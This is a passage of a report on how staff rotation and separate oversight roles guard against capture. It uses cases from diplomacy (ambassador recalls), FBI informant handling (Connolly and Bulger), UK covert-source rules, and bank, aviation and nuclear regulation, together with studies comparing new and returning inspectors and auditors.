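Ambassadors serve three-year terms by custom, but a president can end a posting at any time. In his first week in office in 2017, Donald Trump demanded the immediate resignation of all politically appointed ambassadors. A year later, according to Malis, 57 ambassador posts were empty.

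Trump's second administration went further and recalled career diplomats in large numbers. The Associated Press reported in December 2025 that the administration had told nearly 30 career diplomats heading embassies that their postings would end in January 2026. They had taken up those posts under President Biden, and they kept their jobs in the Foreign Service. The State Department called the recall a standard process and said a president was entitled to ambassadors who would advance his agenda.

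A recall of this kind is different from rotation. It may produce an embassy that agrees more with the White House, but this is not evidence that the previous ambassador had gone native. As Smith and colleagues argued in 1974, diplomats can disagree with a government's policy because they see the national interest differently. A president may still want to replace them for disagreeing, and has the authority to do so.

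The turnover study gives some reason to expect a mass recall to do harm, especially since the departures that seemed to matter were those of career ambassadors. But its estimates don't apply directly, because its method captures turnovers on the normal schedule and effectively leaves out ambassadors whom a president dismisses early. A mass recall could do more harm per post than scheduled turnover, because Washington has to find many successors at once. It could also do less, if host governments already believed the outgoing ambassadors had no influence with the president.

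### Bodine and the FBI

Barbara Bodine's quarrel with the FBI over the size and weapons of its team in Yemen is hard to classify because the facts fit both clientitis and sound judgement. She acted within her legal powers when she kept out the chief investigator, John O'Neill, because an ambassador directs nearly all American government employees in the host country and can refuse them entry.

On the less favourable reading, Bodine put the Yemeni government's comfort ahead of a murder investigation. The United States had a clear interest in finding out who had attacked its warship, and the FBI had the expertise to investigate a bombing, which she lacked. On this view, an ambassador maintains relations with a government to serve American interests, and Bodine lost sight of that when she kept the lead investigator out of Yemen to protect those relations.

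Bodine disagreed. She later wrote that diplomatic relations determine whether Americans can operate in a country at all, and that "our actions must not subvert our goals". The FBI was working on Yemeni territory, and a gunfight between its agents and local forces could have ended the investigation. Others on the scene thought the danger was real. A State Department investigator told an interviewer that marines and FBI agents had rushed in "like they were attacking Aden rather than coming to do an investigation". Another diplomat remembered the situation as close to getting out of control, with paranoia on top of a legitimate threat.

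These witnesses support Bodine's account of the danger, but like her, they worked for the State Department. The colleague test needs somebody from outside both the State Department and the FBI, such as a police investigator who has worked in other countries. Such a person might have agreed with Bodine that the FBI needed fewer rifles and still thought excluding O'Neill was a mistake. Nobody can now check whether a larger team would have found more or provoked the violence she feared.

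Rotation would probably not have prevented the quarrel, since a new ambassador would have been subject to the same role effect, but a vacancy in the post might have. Malis suspects that a deputy temporarily in charge would have had the legal power to keep O'Neill out but would not have used it. The FBI would then have got its way because of when the last ambassador happened to leave, whether or not its plan was better.

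## How do intelligence and police services keep officers from siding with their sources?

When an ambassador argues for the host country, journalists, colleagues at neighbouring embassies and others who know the country can disagree. Few people know enough to challenge a handler, the officer who meets and manages a source. A source secretly gives information to a police or intelligence service, often at the risk of their life, so the service tells as few people as possible who the source is. The handler's colleagues may therefore never notice that he has begun to make excuses for the source.

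The work also requires a closeness that other agencies try to prevent. Nuclear inspectors may not accept a meal from the plant, but a handler has to win the trust of someone who could die if the handler makes a mistake. The handler's career also depends on the source's value. The FBI credits sources with "statistical accomplishments" such as indictments and convictions, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005). A handler who reports that a prized source is lying or committing murder may lose the person who brings him the most credit. Bank examiners may hope for a job with the bank, but a handler's reward for protecting a source comes from his own employer.

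### Connolly and Bulger

In the mid-1970s John Connolly, an FBI agent investigating organised crime in Boston, recruited the gangster James "Whitey" Bulger, a subject of one of his own investigations, as an informant. Bulger informed for about 15 years. His partner Stephen Flemmi had started earlier, and according to the House Committee on Government Reform's *Everything Secret Degenerates* (2004), the Boston office used the two men for "nearly a quarter of a century". They gave the FBI information about the Mafia while leading a gang of their own. In 2001 prosecutors charged Bulger with 19 murders and Flemmi with 10, all from their years as informants.

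After his arrest in 1995, Flemmi claimed that the FBI had promised to protect him and Bulger. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts heard evidence for ten months and set out the findings in *United States v. Salemme* (1999). The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General described evidence that Connolly and a supervisor, John Morris, had filed false reports of what the two sources told them, ignored signs that they were extorting people, and passed them confidential information. Connolly also warned Bulger that an indictment was coming, and Bulger fled. Connolly had retired from the FBI about four years earlier, so moving him to another city would not necessarily have ended his loyalty.

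A jury convicted Connolly in 2002 of racketeering, obstruction of justice and making false statements. It acquitted him of leaking information that led to the deaths of people cooperating with the FBI, but in 2008 a Florida jury convicted him of second-degree murder for another of the gang's killings.

The FBI had rules that could have stopped this. The head of the Boston office was supposed to consult the chief federal prosecutor personally before letting a source take part in crimes with a serious risk of violence, and to review such permission every 90 days. He delegated this to the handler and the handler's immediate supervisor, the two people most likely to be attached to the source. Another manager considered only how productive a source was, ignoring crimes the source might be committing. The office once formally closed Flemmi as a source, but his handler never told him and had more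 than 40 contacts with him over the next three years.

Prosecutors did no better at checking the FBI. Jeremiah O'Sullivan, a former US Attorney, told the House Committee on Government Reform that it "would have precipitated World War III" if he had tried to intervene in the FBI's dealings with informants. O'Sullivan had reason to stress how powerless he was, because he had left Bulger and Flemmi out of an earlier indictment for fixing horse races. He told the committee that they had been minor players. When members showed him his own memo saying the opposite, he admitted that he had been caught out.

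A similar case in New York suggests that Boston was not unique. The FBI normally assigned two handlers to each source, but Lindley DeVecchio alone handled Gregory Scarpa, a Mafia captain, from 1980 to 1992. A court found that DeVecchio had given Scarpa confidential information in return for his help. In March 1992, a manager closed Scarpa as a source over credible allegations that he was planning violence. DeVecchio insisted that Scarpa was not, and had him reinstated within about five weeks. That summer, a colleague of DeVecchio's grew suspicious enough to start withholding information about Scarpa from him. But DeVecchio headed the squad, and his subordinates did not report their concerns until January 1994. The Justice Department decided not to prosecute him.

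### What the inspector general found in the files

The Justice Department tightened its informant rules in January 2001, partly because of the Boston case. Three years later, its Office of the Inspector General examined 120 informant files from 12 FBI field offices and found at least one breach in 104 of them (87%). The rules required handlers to review each source at least once a year and record how long the source had had the same handler. Of the 96 files that needed these reviews, 57 lacked at least one. In five cases the FBI should have told the chief federal prosecutor that a source had committed an unauthorised crime. In two it didn't tell the prosecutor's office at all, and in the other three someone other than the head of the field office gave the notice, although the rules required the head to give it.

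The FBI (2005) described the breaches as "administrative non-compliance". That is fair for many of them, since some handlers had only been a few weeks late in repeating the required warnings to a source. The reviewers also picked the files deliberately rather than at random, and a breach doesn't show that a handler had sided with a source. But without the yearly reviews, a supervisor could easily miss that one handler had kept the same source for ten years.

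The same reviewers found breaches in only 12% of the files on undercover operations. A well-run headquarters unit supported those operations with standard forms and a central database, while informant handlers often lacked an up-to-date form. FBI staff told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that the paperwork discouraged some handlers from developing informants and led others to use unregistered sources. Unregistered sources have no files to review, so adding rules can leave supervisors knowing less.

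### A controller who never meets the source

The UK's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 divides the work of managing a source among a handler, a controller and an authorising officer, who must all be different people (the UK government's factsheet *Covert Human Intelligence Sources*). The handler deals with the source day to day and is responsible for the source's security and welfare. The controller oversees how the service uses the source, and the authorising officer decides whether the service may use the source at all. The service must also record every contact and payment, and handlers must report concerns about a source's safety or personal circumstances (the UK government's *CHIS Use and Conduct Authorisation Process*).

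Suppose the police arrest a source after a fight, and his handler, who has known him for six years, wants to telephone them and vouch for him. FBI officials and prosecutors told the inspector general in 2005 that handlers who get too close to their sources sometimes intervene improperly in this way. The controller knows the source only from reports. She isn't his friend and owes him nothing, so she can ask what he has produced lately and whether anyone has confirmed it. If she forbids the call, the handler can blame her and keep the source's trust.

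The controller is, in effect, a permanent version of the colleague in the colleague test. Rotation guards against familiarity by removing the person who has become attached. With a controller, that person can stay, and the attachment matters less because someone who doesn't share it makes the important decisions. This makes the arrangement attractive wherever a long relationship is valuable, perhaps including the work of an AI agent that deals with the same supplier for years.

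Supervision by a controller works only if she keeps her distance from the source. Morris supervised the FBI's organised crime squad in Boston, but he had become close to Bulger and Flemmi himself, so he was no more detached than Connolly. A controller who does keep her distance depends on the handler for information. If the handler files false reports, as Connolly did, she will base her decisions on them, however impartial she is. She therefore needs other ways to get information, such as sending a second officer to some of the meetings or checking the source's claims against other evidence.

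Even a well-informed overseer may not object if she wants the source's information as much as the handler does. "Stakeknife" was the code name of a British Army source inside the IRA from the late 1970s into the 1990s. He met his handlers about once a week, according to a December 2025 summary by the PSNI, Northern Ireland's police service, of the final report of Operation Kenova, the police investigation into his case. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, and the special branch of the local police knew who he was from the beginning. They received his intelligence, including reports that he had helped to abduct and interrogate suspected informers whom the IRA then murdered.

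People outside the relationship between Stakeknife and his handlers had the facts, yet he remained a source for over a decade. *Stakeknife spy inquiry impeded by MI5* (Carroll, 2025) reports that investigators attributed MI5's later efforts to help him evade justice to a "perverse sense of loyalty". Twice, his handlers took him on a "holiday" outside Northern Ireland when they knew police wanted to question him about murder. A controller protects against a handler becoming too familiar with a source, but not against the whole service depending on that source.

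Courts are further removed, but they too rely on the service for facts. In July 2026 the British government promised to tighten its oversight of MI5 after a tribunal found that the service had repeatedly given "a false account" in a case about a neo-Nazi informer accused of attacking his partner. MI5 had sworn that it had neither confirmed nor denied that the man was an informer, but Lawless (2026) reported in *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* that an MI5 officer had told a BBC journalist that he was.

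### Years under a false name

Undercover officers are even more at risk than handlers of siding with the people they spy on, because they spend their days among them and hide who they are. Britain's Undercover Policing Inquiry has been examining two police units that sent officers undercover, the Special Demonstration Squad (1968–2008) and the National Public Order Intelligence Unit (1999–2011). The Week's *A public inquiry is laying bare decades' worth of dubious tactics* reports that about 139 officers used fake identities to spy on more than 1,000 mostly left-wing groups.

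Deployments could last for years. Carlo Soracchi infiltrated socialist and antifascist groups in London from 2000 to 2005. For two of those years he lived with Donna McLean, who did not know he was a police officer, according to the Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *UCPI Daily Reports*. Another officer, known publicly only as HN60, was undercover from 1998 to 2005. He told a police investigation in 2013 and the inquiry in 2022 that he had had no sexual relationship. He admitted one only in July 2026, after the inquiry received new information.

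The Metropolitan Police had long known about the problem. The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry* describes an internal report from about 2014 or 2015 that listed 24 allegations of sexual relationships against 19 undercover officers. The report accepted that the officers had used the relationships to strengthen their cover and "for their own gratification", and called the misconduct a corporate failing. The inquiry has since identified seven more officers.

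As far as these accounts show, the officers deceived the people they lived among and did not take their side, so they did not go native. But the cases are relevant to supervision, because HN60's denials show how little a superior can learn by asking the officer.

The inquiry has said less about time limits. Its chair, Sir John Mitting, published an interim report in June 2023 on the years 1968 to 1982. According to *The end did not justify the means*, a summary by Garden Court Chambers, a group of barristers, the report included long deployments among its concerns and concluded that the Special Demonstration Squad should have closed in the 1970s. Mitting thought only three of the groups infiltrated in that period were dangerous enough to justify infiltration. That finding concerns the choice of targets and doesn't help to set a maximum length for deployments, since even a short one among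 harmless campaigners would have been unjustified.

In the *Undercover Policing Inquiry Tranche 1 Interim Report*, Mitting declined to draw general conclusions about how managers regarded deceitful sexual relationships. Fuller answers would have to come in later reports. The Home Office began consulting on the inquiry's future in summer 2026, so it is uncertain whether the inquiry will finish its work.

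### Can a source's trust be handed over?

The FBI limits how long one handler may keep a source. After five consecutive years, the head of the field office must personally approve the arrangement and have good cause. When the inspector general asked for these approvals, the FBI's computer system couldn't list them, so an official compiled a partial list of 37 sources who had kept the same handler for at least five years. For eight of them, nobody had recorded a reason. The reasons for the other 29 were generally the source's trust in the handler, their rapport and the source's productivity. The FBI produced no evidence that anyone had ever refused a request, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management* (2019).

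Such reasons don't distinguish a good relationship from a corrupt one. Connolly could have cited rapport and productivity too.

There are still serious reasons to leave a good handler in place. A source may have agreed to take the risk only because of one person's promises, and may stop talking rather than start again with a stranger. The FBI's definition of good cause also covers sources whose information is so technical that a new handler might not understand it. A new handler may also be easier to deceive, because he doesn't remember what the source said three years ago. Assigning two handlers from the start would make a later change easier, since the source would already know one of them. But the second handler could also inherit any improper bargain, as a successor can in the bribery model.

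In December 2015 the FBI dropped a source's length of service from the scoring system it used to choose which sources to review. FBI officials told the auditors that length of service was not a useful sign of risk. The auditors wanted the FBI to have strong evidence for dropping this factor, and cited past misconduct, including that of a handler who had repeatedly entertained a long-term source at home.

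Neither position is based on measurements of rotation's effect. The evidence consists of cases and inquiries, and because inquiries usually begin after something has gone wrong, they examine long relationships that ended in murder but rarely those that worked well for 20 years. A fair test would compare sources whose handlers left for unrelated reasons, such as retirement, with sources who kept their handlers. Independent reviewers would need to check the sources' crimes and the accuracy of their information, and count how many stopped cooperating after the change.

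There is slightly better evidence for outside review. A joint committee of the FBI and the Justice Department must approve the continued use of many long-term sources. Between February 2016 and November 2018 it made 414 decisions, and in about a third of them it closed the source or attached a condition, question or recommendation. One of the sources it closed was a child sex offender. These figures suggest that reviewers with no relationship to the source noticed problems or made requests that the field offices had not dealt with, though they don't show that the handlers were biased.

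Outside review also suffers when the reviewers keep changing. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that turnover among managers had helped keep the FBI from finishing an updated manual for checking sources. From July 2017 to August 2018, a single supervisor was responsible for the reviews of long-term sources, and she said she had not received adequate training. She trained her successor, who told the auditors that he checked only whether the annual reports were complete and did not look deeply into the files.

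## How do regulators come to favour the firms they supervise?

Unlike a handler's secret meetings with a source, a regulator's dealings with a firm produce letters, ratings and inspection reports that other officials can read. Favouritism is still hard to prove, because a favourable report on a bank may mean that the examiner went easy on it or that the bank is sound. Scholars call such favouritism regulatory capture, but disagree about how it happens and whether anybody has to intend it. Whether moving staff would help depends partly on which explanation is right.

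### Three accounts of capture

The economist George Stigler introduced the idea in 1971, arguing that an industry buys regulation from politicians. Firms want things that only a government can provide, such as subsidies, fixed prices and barriers to new competitors. Politicians want votes and money, and a well-organised industry can supply both. Consumers pay for the arrangement, but each loses too little to bother fighting it. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since 1938.

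Of the five routes, this is mainly reciprocity, with some career incentive where the industry finds jobs for its political friends. The industry makes this exchange with politicians, and rotating inspectors can't undo it because the favour is already in the law they enforce. According to GAO's 2017 review of the Federal Reserve, recent research is mostly about firms that try to weaken or escape rules, which can also happen inside a single inspection team.

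After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the law professor James Kwak used the term "cultural capture" to explain why regulators who had taken nothing from the banks so often agreed with them. He argued that regulators more readily accept the views of people who seem like themselves (identity), people they look up to (status) and people they know (relationships). Identity and relationships belong to the familiarity route. Status fits less neatly, since an examiner can defer to a famous banker she has never met. All three matter most when a question is too technical for an examiner to settle alone, so cultural capture overlaps with information dependence.

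Rotation ends an examiner's relationships with particular bankers, but the managers at the next bank will have similar degrees and even higher salaries. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020) lists ways to influence examiners, including using status to impress or intimidate them and making cooperation more pleasant than confrontation. A bank can do both in its first meeting with a newly assigned examiner.

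The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think people diagnose capture too easily. They reserve the word for regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" by the "intent and action of the industry itself". A critic therefore has to show what the public interest required, that regulation moved away from it, and that the industry intended and acted to cause the shift. Without such a standard, critics can call any decision they dislike "capture", much as staff at headquarters may say that a colleague who disagrees has gone native.

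By this standard, the inspector who copies the engineers' explanation of a failed pump test has not been captured if the engineers believed it and weren't trying to influence her. The standard also excludes changes in an official's views that come only from holding the job. GAO wanted to cover lapses that the industry had not caused, so it uses the broader term "threats to supervisory independence". That term is more useful for deciding whether to rotate people, because an agency wants somebody to check the gauge whatever the engineers intended.

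An agency's own goals can lead its staff to favour the firms they supervise. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, once had a vision statement that included helping them "compete effectively with other providers of financial services". An examiner who spared a bank an expensive demand could reasonably think she was doing her job. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2019 that the OCC had revised the statement in 2013, after a group of foreign and former regulators questioned that goal.

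### Three weeks at the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, invited David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what the New York Fed should learn from the financial crisis (Beim, 2014). Beim found that examiners relied on good relations with bankers to do their work and often believed "that a non-confrontational style will enhance that process", according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. In other words, examiners deferred to the banks partly because they depended on them for information.

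Beim also blamed the New York Fed's own habits. According to the summary in Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014), managers decided by consensus and sent findings through layers of vetting that watered them down, while examiners feared contradicting their superiors. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to take the remark out, but he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

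Three weeks is a short time to befriend bankers or earn a job offer. If the remark is accurate, newcomers were probably learning deference from their colleagues, and moving them every five years would only spread it to other teams. But the remark is one person's impression, from a time when many people wanted an explanation for the crisis. Beim told the Senate in 2014 that the capture was "weak", meaning that the New York Fed enforced its rules too gently out of deference to the banks.

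Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as an examiner of the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to soften the finding. The Fed dismissed her after about seven months. News reports in 2014 were based on some 46 hours of meetings she had secretly recorded. Segarra claimed that the Fed had fired her for following Beim's recommendations, which it had not followed itself, according to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014).

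The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had fired her solely for poor performance. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding whether she had been right about Goldman. The recordings reveal how her superiors talked about the bank, but not what an examiner with no history at either institution would have thought of Goldman's policy.

At the Senate hearing in November 2014, Dudley compared a bank supervisor to a fire warden rather than a police officer on the beat. A fire warden needs the cooperation of the people in the building. Some of what Segarra saw as capture may therefore have come from the role itself, as the Fed defined it. If so, her replacement would have faced the same pressure.

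The New York Fed reorganised its supervision after Beim's report, and from 2010 a committee of officials from Washington and several regional Reserve Banks oversaw the supervision of the largest firms. But in 2016 the Fed's inspector general found that individual managers in New York still determined how freely their teams could speak. GAO counts vetting by several people as a protection against capture, although Beim had blamed layers of vetting for weak findings. Both can be right, because vetting can expose a manager who is too soft if it records a junior examiner's objection, but may remove the objection if it continues until everyone agrees. In 2017 the Fed launched a programme for raising and recording divergent views.

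### Southwest Airlines and its FAA supervisor

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it had missed mandatory checks for fatigue cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. The aircraft should have stayed on the ground until the airline had checked them, but the FAA supervisor responsible for Southwest's maintenance let them keep flying, and they made another 1,451 flights. Several of the planes turned out to have cracks. Two inspectors, Charalambe Boutris and Douglas Peters, took their concerns to Congress, which held a hearing in April 2008.

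The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA office overseeing Southwest had become too cooperative with the airline. Familiarity was probably one reason, since Southwest's manager for dealing with the FAA was a former FAA inspector who had worked under the office's supervisor. FAA policy also encouraged the agency to treat Southwest as a partner. Airlines could avoid a penalty by reporting and fixing their own violations, and since 2003 the agency had formally called them its customers.

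Boutris and Peters also dealt with Southwest and objected, so a long association with the airline did not sway everyone. Rotating only the ordinary inspectors could have removed the people who noticed the problem and left their supervisor in place. The inspector general recommended that the FAA periodically rotate supervisors.

### Nuclear inspectors and the hole at Davis-Besse

The NRC limits resident inspectors' tours to ten years as a precaution against familiarity, but the best-known failure of American nuclear oversight in recent decades had other causes.

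In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold in the pressure. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had seen signs of the leak but had not understood how serious they were. The company later admitted that its employees had given the NRC false information about the lid's condition. The NRC depended on the company for information, and a new inspector who read the same documents might have made the same mistake.

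NRC headquarters decided when Davis-Besse had to shut. In autumn 2001 its staff drafted an order for the plant to close for inspection by the end of the year, but the NRC let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The commission's chairman disputed this. Either way, limiting resident inspectors' tours could hardly have changed a decision made at headquarters.

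### Who has to move at the banking regulators?

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). GAO's reports from 2017 to 2024 describe the following rules.

| Agency | Role | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Managers of teams that supervise the largest firms | 5 years |
| OCC | Examiners-in-charge of large banks | 5 years, then a different bank |
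| OCC | Team leads at large banks | 10 years, then a different position, possibly at the same bank |
| FDIC | Examiners-in-charge of large banks | 5 years, then at least 2 years away from that bank |
| FDIC | Examiners-in-charge of small banks | 2 examinations in a row |
| FDIC | Case managers | None |

The OCC's rule for team leads still lets them stay at one bank for 20 years, for example by spending ten years on its credit risk and another ten on its asset management. In 2018 the rotation policy covered only managers, who made up 23.2% of the staff in large-bank supervision. The others worked under a union agreement that did not include it. OCC officials told GAO that they were interested in extending the policy to those employees but had no date for doing so.

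When GAO reviewed the OCC, the OCC judged its risk of capture by only two measures: the tone of its press coverage and whether examiners had rotated on time. On this basis it considered the risk "actively managed". But the rotation measure shows only whether the OCC followed its own rule, since every examiner could move on schedule and still be too lenient at each bank. OCC officials answered that capture is difficult to measure and that they had other safeguards, such as reviews by senior staff. The OCC has since added data on ethics issues when employees leave for other jobs.

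Agencies can also change where examiners work. American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks* reports that Jonathan Fiechter, a former OCC official who led the outside review of the agency, advised moving examiners from the banks' premises to shared offices, where they could compare notes with examiners of other banks. This would reduce both familiarity and dependence on the bank for information, while keeping examiners' knowledge of the bank. The OCC began to move its teams out, but reversed course in 2017 because its head considered the plan impractical.

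The OCC disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations in 2019. Most of these disputes were about records. The OCC argued that writing down internal deliberations would take time from supervision, and that several levels of review already guarded against capture. Still, by October 2022, according to GAO, it had changed its examination template to require examiners to explain why any problem they had proposed to raise was missing from the final letter to the bank. A reviewer can use that explanation to see where a finding was dropped, however long the examiner has been at the bank.

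### The FDIC's case managers

An FDIC case manager works in a regional office, reviews examiners' draft reports and handles communications with the bank. In 2020 GAO treated case managers as a safeguard against captured examiners. In 2024, after the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, it treated them as a possible source of capture.

Examiners interviewed for GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) described biased behaviour by case managers at two institutions, including informal meetings with banks that may have been inappropriate. They also said managers had changed or deleted findings without consulting them. One examiner-in-charge learned that findings had been removed only after seeing the final report the bank received. GAO recommended that the FDIC consider requiring case managers to rotate.

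The FDIC disagreed, arguing that case managers are a defence against capture, that GAO had overlooked other controls, and that the Federal Reserve and OCC have no comparable position. It added that case managers visit banks only for occasional meetings. GAO kept its recommendation but limited it to the largest and most complex banks that the FDIC supervises.

Distance from the bank offers some protection, as it does for the controller of a secret source. But a controller doesn't normally meet the source, whereas a case manager is one of the bank's main contacts and can change the examiners' conclusions. The FDIC also objected that some findings seemed to rest on interviews alone. It could not check the specific allegations, because GAO had promised the examiners anonymity after they expressed fear of retaliation.

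The recommendation was still open in June 2026, when GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) urged the FDIC to act on it. By then the FDIC had introduced procedures for managers to consult the examination team before making substantive changes to the team's findings. These procedures may do more than rotation to address the incidents the examiners described, because they apply to new case managers as well as long-serving ones. Rotation may also be getting harder to arrange. American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns* reported that the FDIC planned to shrink its large-bank examination programme in 2026 after losing many staff.

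### Does GAO show that rotation works?

GAO argues from principles of independence. Its framework, set out in 2019, adapts an economic model of collusion. In simplified notation, an agency is safe from capture if

k × B ≤ C

Here B is what the industry gains by capturing supervision, k is how easily it can offer inducements, and C is the strength of the agency's culture of independence and public service. Rotation lowers B, because a bank that wins over an examiner benefits for fewer years. A ban on owning bank shares lowers k, and good training raises C.

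GAO used this inequality to sort policies but put no numbers into it. It compared the agencies' practices with their own rules and with federal standards for internal control. It examined records from three OCC examinations and ten FDIC-supervised banks, and warned that neither sample represented its agency's work as a whole. The review is good evidence of which safeguards exist and whether staff follow them, but it can't show whether supervision improves when examiners move, or whether a five-year limit is better than three or ten.

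The framework is also less suited to capture that involves no inducement. It comes from a theory in which one side offers the other something, as in Stigler's account, but an examiner who admires bankers can favour them without being offered anything. GAO allows for this under culture, though rotation does little about it if the next team admires bankers too.

The failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in 2023 also reveal little about rotation, because they are only two cases with many possible causes. The Federal Reserve, which had rotation rules, supervised Silicon Valley Bank, and the FDIC, whose case managers did not have to move, supervised Signature. Both agencies had identified problems as early as 2018, but neither took enforcement action before the banks failed. GAO thought the Fed's lack of enforceable rules on bank governance might have contributed to its delay. A better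 test of rotation would compare what old and new examiners find at the same banks.

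## Do fresh inspectors and auditors find more?

Researchers have compared new inspectors and auditors with returning ones at clothing factories, restaurants, medical-device plants and companies that publish accounts. Inspectors who are new to a site generally report more faults than returning inspectors, though the difference is small in the largest factory study. When a new accountant takes over an American company's audit, audit quality hardly changes on average.

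A new inspector or auditor has no friends at the site and no fixed idea of where its faults lie, but she also lacks her predecessor's knowledge of it. Which matters more probably depends on the job. An inspector can spot a locked fire exit on her first visit, but an auditor may need years to learn where a company with subsidiaries in 40 countries could hide a loss.

### Factory auditors

Many brands pay social auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories, including fire safety, wages and child labour. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Some teams included a person who had audited the factory before, and others were entirely new to it.

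Factories repair some of what an auditor reports, so later audits find less, whoever does them. A factory's second audit produced nearly one violation fewer than its first. To avoid mistaking this for an effect of familiarity, Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself and adjusted for how many audits it had already had. In simplified form, their model is

expected violations = exp(a + bR + other factors)

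Here, a is the factory's usual level, and R is 1 if someone on the team has audited the factory before and 0 if nobody has. They estimated b at −0.04. Since exp(−0.04) is about 0.96, teams with a returning auditor reported about 4% fewer violations. The published figures imply a margin of error from almost no difference to about 8% fewer.

Other differences between teams mattered at least as much.

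| Difference between audits | Change in violations per audit (average 6.5) |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the brand | −0.6 |
| The best-trained member has taken one more training course | +0.14 |
| All-female team instead of all-male | +0.35 |

By these estimates, two extra training courses would roughly make up for having a returning auditor. General experience matters more. The coefficients imply that a team reports about a fifth more violations when its longest-serving member has five years at the auditing company rather than one. A brand that replaced a returning veteran with a beginner would therefore probably get a less thorough audit. Rotating experienced auditors avoids this, because they still know the trade when they move to an unfamiliar factory.

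The auditing company did not assign its staff at random. Its managers told Short and colleagues that they chose auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader on each team. None of these is obviously related to how many violations a factory has, but managers could have had other reasons. An audit that finds fewer violations also isn't necessarily worse. Returning auditors may have learned which technical breaches are harmless, and nobody measured the factories' true number of violations.

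### Restaurants and medical-device plants

The economists Ginger Jin and Jungmin Lee found a larger gap among Florida restaurant inspectors. In *A Tale of Repetition*, which covers 2003 to 2010, inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than inspectors on their second visit. The gap was wider when the previous inspector had visited more often. Jin and Lee attributed part of this raw difference to some inspectors being stricter than others, and the rest to fresh eyes.

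A reminder can have a similar effect without a change of inspector. Florida gave its restaurant inspectors a handheld device that listed about 1,000 possible violations. Lee and Jin's *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* found that inspectors then detected 11% more violations. Newcomers may find more partly because they check items that a regular visitor has stopped thinking about.

Violation counts depend on the inspector's own judgement, which is what's in doubt. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) instead looked at whether a medical-device plant later had to recall a product, an outcome the investigator doesn't control. The study covered 4,767 inspections by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over seven years, including 1,570 return visits by the same investigator.

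The result of an investigator's first visit to a plant predicted later recalls well. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), Ball said that results from repeat visits were "not nearly as predictive" and that the findings suggested a risk of complacency. A plant's risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits, whatever result the investigator reported. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* gives the increase as 21% after the same investigator's second visit and 57% after the third.

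The FDA may have sent the same investigator back to plants it was already worried about, and those plants would have had more recalls whoever inspected them. The figure for third visits is also less certain than the one for second visits, because Ball and colleagues had only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits. Still, the decline in predictive power is harder to explain by how the FDA assigned investigators, because a careful investigator should be able to tell good plants from bad ones even among plants the agency worries about.

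### Banks with two supervisors

Many American banks have a state charter, and state and federal supervisors take turns examining them. The state's banking department examines a bank, and 12 or 18 months later the FDIC or the Federal Reserve does. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings the two supervisors gave the same bank. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that the study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010.

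The comparison between federal and state bank supervisors is cleaner than the ones for factories and plants, because the law fixes the order of visits and nobody can send the stricter supervisor to the weaker bank. Agarwal and colleagues found that federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, who then partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. A lower rating isn't necessarily a more accurate one, but banks whose state supervisors had been relatively lenient were more likely to fall into severe distress later.

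Freshness can't explain this gap, since each agency returns to the bank every two or three years. Agarwal and colleagues attribute it to differences in how much supervisors care about the local economy and in their staff and money. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, or for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

If state examiners go easy on banks because the state needs their lending, their leniency is a role effect, and ordinary rotation leaves it in place. Alternation can counter it by bringing in an examiner with a different employer and task. But the strict supervisor conducts only every other examination, and the lenient one can undo some of that work at the next.

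### The rules for company auditors

A company that sells shares to the public must have an outside accounting firm audit its accounts. One partner of the firm leads the audit, and another reviews it. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress tightened the rules with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Both partners must now leave a client after five consecutive years and stay away for another five. The profession's earlier rule let lead partners stay for seven years and kept them away for only two.

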